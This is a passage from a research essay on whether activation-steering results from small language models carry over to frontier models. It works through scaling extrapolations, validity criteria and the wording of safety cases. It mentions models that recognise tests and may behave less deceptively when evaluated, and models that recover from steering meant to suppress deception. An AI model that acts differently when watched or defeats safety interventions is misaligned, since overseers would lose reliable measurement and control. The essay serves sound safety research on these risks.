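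It also isn't obvious what counts as the same mechanism in two models. Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, lists five ways in which components of different models can correspond:

- They perform the same function.
- They appear at a similar point in training.
- They have similar positions in the network.
- They relate to other components in the same way.
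- They occupy similar regions of the space of weights or activations.

Trott compared when and where attention heads that attend to the previous token emerged in nine training runs at each of four Pythia sizes, from 14 to 410 million parameters. The heads emerged at similar times across runs and sizes, typically after about 2 billion tokens of training, but their positions in the network varied considerably. If steering directions also vary in position, a larger model could have an equivalent direction at a different relative depth, and a test at one fixed layer would miss it.

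Post-training seems to be less of an obstacle. *Small Vectors, Big Effects* moved trained vectors for maths reasoning between base, instruction-tuned and maths-specialised versions of models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, and most transfers kept some of the benefit. But those versions share a width and depth, so the vectors needed no mapping, and their post-training was probably lighter than a frontier system's.

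### From 14 billion parameters to one trillion

The slope that Wu and colleagues estimated for Qwen3 shows how little a trend among small models can predict. Its 95 percent interval runs from −0.11 to +0.73 per doubling of model size. Going from 14 billion parameters to one trillion takes about 6.2 doublings:

log₂(1,000 / 14) ≈ 6.2

Multiplying by the two ends of the interval gives a change of −0.7 to +4.5. The measured effects in the five models ranged from about 7 to 17, and the 14-billion-parameter model scored 13.1. A trillion-parameter model would therefore score between 12.4 and 17.6, so steering would work about as well as it does in the 14-billion-parameter model, or somewhat better.

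The next model in the family, Qwen3 32B, falls outside such a range. It is 1.2 doublings larger than the 14-billion-parameter model, so the same calculation predicts an effect of 13.0 to 14.0, but Wu and colleagues measured 4.9, with an interval of 2.7 to 7.2. Their coarser search over layers and doses may explain part of the gap. Numerical precision probably doesn't explain it, since runs at two precisions gave 4.9 and 4.3.

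The range is too narrow because the slope's interval leaves out variation between models. With that variation included, an ordinary regression gives a 95 percent prediction interval of about −22 to +51 for a single new model with one trillion parameters, which is too wide to be useful.

Even that interval depends on three doubtful assumptions:

- **The trend is a straight line.** The curve fitted to Llama 2 falls steeply and then levels off, so a line through its first two points would be badly wrong at the third.
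- **The model belongs to the same family.** Among the other models that Wu and colleagues tested, effects ranged from 4.5 to 29.4, a wider spread than within Qwen3.
- **Training stays the same.** The Qwen3 models were base versions, while released frontier systems have had extensive post-training.

Parameter count is also ambiguous for mixture-of-experts models, such as Vitenko's two largest, which use only some of their parameters for each token. A trillion-parameter model that used 50 billion per token would be 6.2 doublings above the 14-billion-parameter model by total size but only 1.8 by active size. Even with an accurate forecast of this score, we would not know what dose the model can take before its text collapses.

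### The case for small models as test beds

*Position* (2025) makes the strongest claim for small models. It argues that safety interventions discovered in small open models "reliably transfer" to much larger proprietary ones, and that frontier developers should have to release small "analog" models for this research. It cites scaling laws, similarities between models' internal representations, and experiments that moved interventions between models of different sizes.

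The shared architecture gives this argument some support. *Linear Representation Transferability Hypothesis* (2025) proposes learning a map from a small model's activations to a larger one's and using it to transfer steering vectors. Vitenko's experiment shows that a similar approach can work across a more than hundredfold range of model sizes. Wu and colleagues found steering effects in models with up to 72 billion parameters, which also suggests that these effects don't disappear as models grow.

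Scaling laws offer less support. König and colleagues cite a case in which developers accurately predicted the performance of a 67-billion-parameter model from models trained with a thousandth of the computing power. But most scaling laws predict loss on text similar to the training data, and this loss changes smoothly with model size. Predictions of other outcomes have had mixed success, and several laws became inaccurate when the mix of training data changed.

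Small models also make careful controls practical. Trott could compare nine training runs per size, at 16 stages of training, on a laptop. Nobody is likely to train a frontier model nine times to find out whether a result depends on the random starting weights.

There is better reason to expect some findings to generalise than others. *AIs at the current capability level may be important for future safety* favours techniques that have principled, robust reasons for working. By that standard, the need to measure a push relative to activation length should apply to models of any size, because it follows from how normalisation works. There is no similar reason to expect the best dose found by a search on one model to carry over to another.

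### The case that they mislead

*Steering Might Stop Working Soon* predicts that steering with a single vector will fail on stronger models, and advises researchers to prepare now. It cites the narrowing usable range in Gemma 3, examples of recovery in Llama 3.3 70B, and the rapid growth of test awareness. Claude 3 Opus remarked on an unrealistic test in March 2024. By February 2026, the evaluation group Apollo could not rule out that test awareness partly explained the low rates of deception it measured in Claude Opus 4.6.

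McKenzie and colleagues warn that a model's ability to recover from an intervention could interfere with safety steering as well as protect the model from attackers who manipulate its activations. The restarts they found don't depend on the type of vector. Vectors built from Wikipedia text led to successful restarts in 3.6 percent of answers, close to the 3.8 percent with sparse-autoencoder features.

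Trott raises the more general problem that the available models aren't a representative sample of possible ones, because developers release models for research or commercial reasons. Adding more open models to a study doesn't fix this if they all differ from frontier systems in the same way, such as having had less post-training.

Readers of the forum post objected that it tested only the simplest form of steering, and that methods may improve as models do. The author agreed that better methods should be tested but replied that safety would then depend on continually finding better ones. Another reader suggested that Google's safety training, rather than size, might have made the larger Gemma models resistant. The author thought it unlikely that Google had done this deliberately.

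The evidence that small-model results don't carry over is thin, since it comes mainly from one large model that restarts and a small experiment with factual questions. But saying that they transfer reliably would also be too strong, because Vitenko had to retune the dose for each larger model, and models of every size lost accuracy on hard problems.

The two sides may disagree partly because they are considering different steering targets. Reducing a habit such as rechecking may stay easy at any size, while a false belief may become harder to impose as models grow and store facts more redundantly. Researchers could test this by steering every size of model in one family towards both kinds of target and comparing the usable ranges of steering strength. If only the range for false beliefs narrowed with size, small models would be reasonable stand-ins for frontier systems in studies of habits,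 but poor ones in studies of test awareness, because suppressing test awareness means making a model falsely treat a test as real use.

### What a paper should report

König and colleagues assess research designs by four kinds of validity. They apply the scheme to changes in training, but it also suits steering. Steering a single model is a controlled experiment, while comparing released models of different sizes is an observational study, because the models also differ in other ways. The table adapts the scheme to papers that make claims about larger models.

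| Validity | Question for a steering study | What to report |
|---|---|---|
| Statistical | Would other models give a similar estimate? | Number of models and families, with intervals that reflect variation between models |
| Internal | Did this direction cause the change? | Effects of other vectors at the same dose |
| External | Does the result hold at the larger size? | A prediction made before testing a larger model, and every setting that had to change |
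| Construct | Does the test measure the safety behaviour in question? | Results on that behaviour, not only on an easier substitute |

Internal validity requires, at minimum, a control with random vectors of the same length as the real one. Raj also used control vectors scaled to disturb unrelated predictions as much as the real vector does, which checks whether the effect comes from general disruption. Controls with vectors for other concepts are also useful, because they showed a lack of specificity in Qwen that random vectors would not have revealed.

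König and colleagues stress that experiments on small models alone can't establish that a result holds for larger ones. If a chosen setting fails its final test, Raj doesn't search for another. Researchers could apply the same rule across model sizes. They would develop the method on models with up to 14 billion parameters, publish the dose, effect and damage they expect in a 70-billion-parameter model, and then test the method on that model. If the original dose failed and a new one worked, they would report both results.

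Testing a method on easy targets can make it look better than it is. In Qwen3 8B, Wu and colleagues found an average effect of 20.4 for objects but only 7.5 for abstract concepts. *Geometric Routing Enables Causal Expert Control in Mixture of Experts* (2026) steered a small model through its experts, the sub-networks that a mixture-of-experts model chooses between. The effect was 321 percent for words about time but only 19 to 20 percent for military and legal content. Success with an easy category is therefore weak evidence that a direction for deception will work.

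A paper should report total and active parameters, along with the details recorded in a fair test of tolerance, and include a benchmark that the larger model doesn't already solve. When an intervention fails, the paper should report whether the model collapsed, didn't respond or changed in the wrong way, because each failure implies something different about larger models.

### Wording a safety case

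A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system's risk stays within acceptable limits. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) explains that it covers the hazards, the ways harm could occur and the measures taken against them. Results from small models can support the choice of a measure, but a developer has little reason to extrapolate from them when it can test its own frontier model directly.

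"Steering suppresses deception in language models" would be too broad a claim. A developer could instead write, with its own figures in place of these invented ones:

> We chose this intervention because it reduced deceptive answers in eight open models from two families, with 1 to 72 billion parameters. Those results do not establish that it works in the deployed model, so we tested it there at a dose of 0.2. Deceptive answers fell from 6 to 2 percent, while random vectors of the same length had no measurable effect. We have not tested conversations longer than 50 turns.

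An outside researcher without access to the deployed model can't test whether a small-model result carries over to it. *Geometric Routing* handles this limit well by warning that its effects "may change at billion-parameter scale" and calling for tests at that scale. A developer making a safety case needs to go further and explain what protects users if the intervention has no effect on the larger model. If the developer has no other safeguard, it should treat the risk as unmitigated until someone has tested the intervention on the deployed model.
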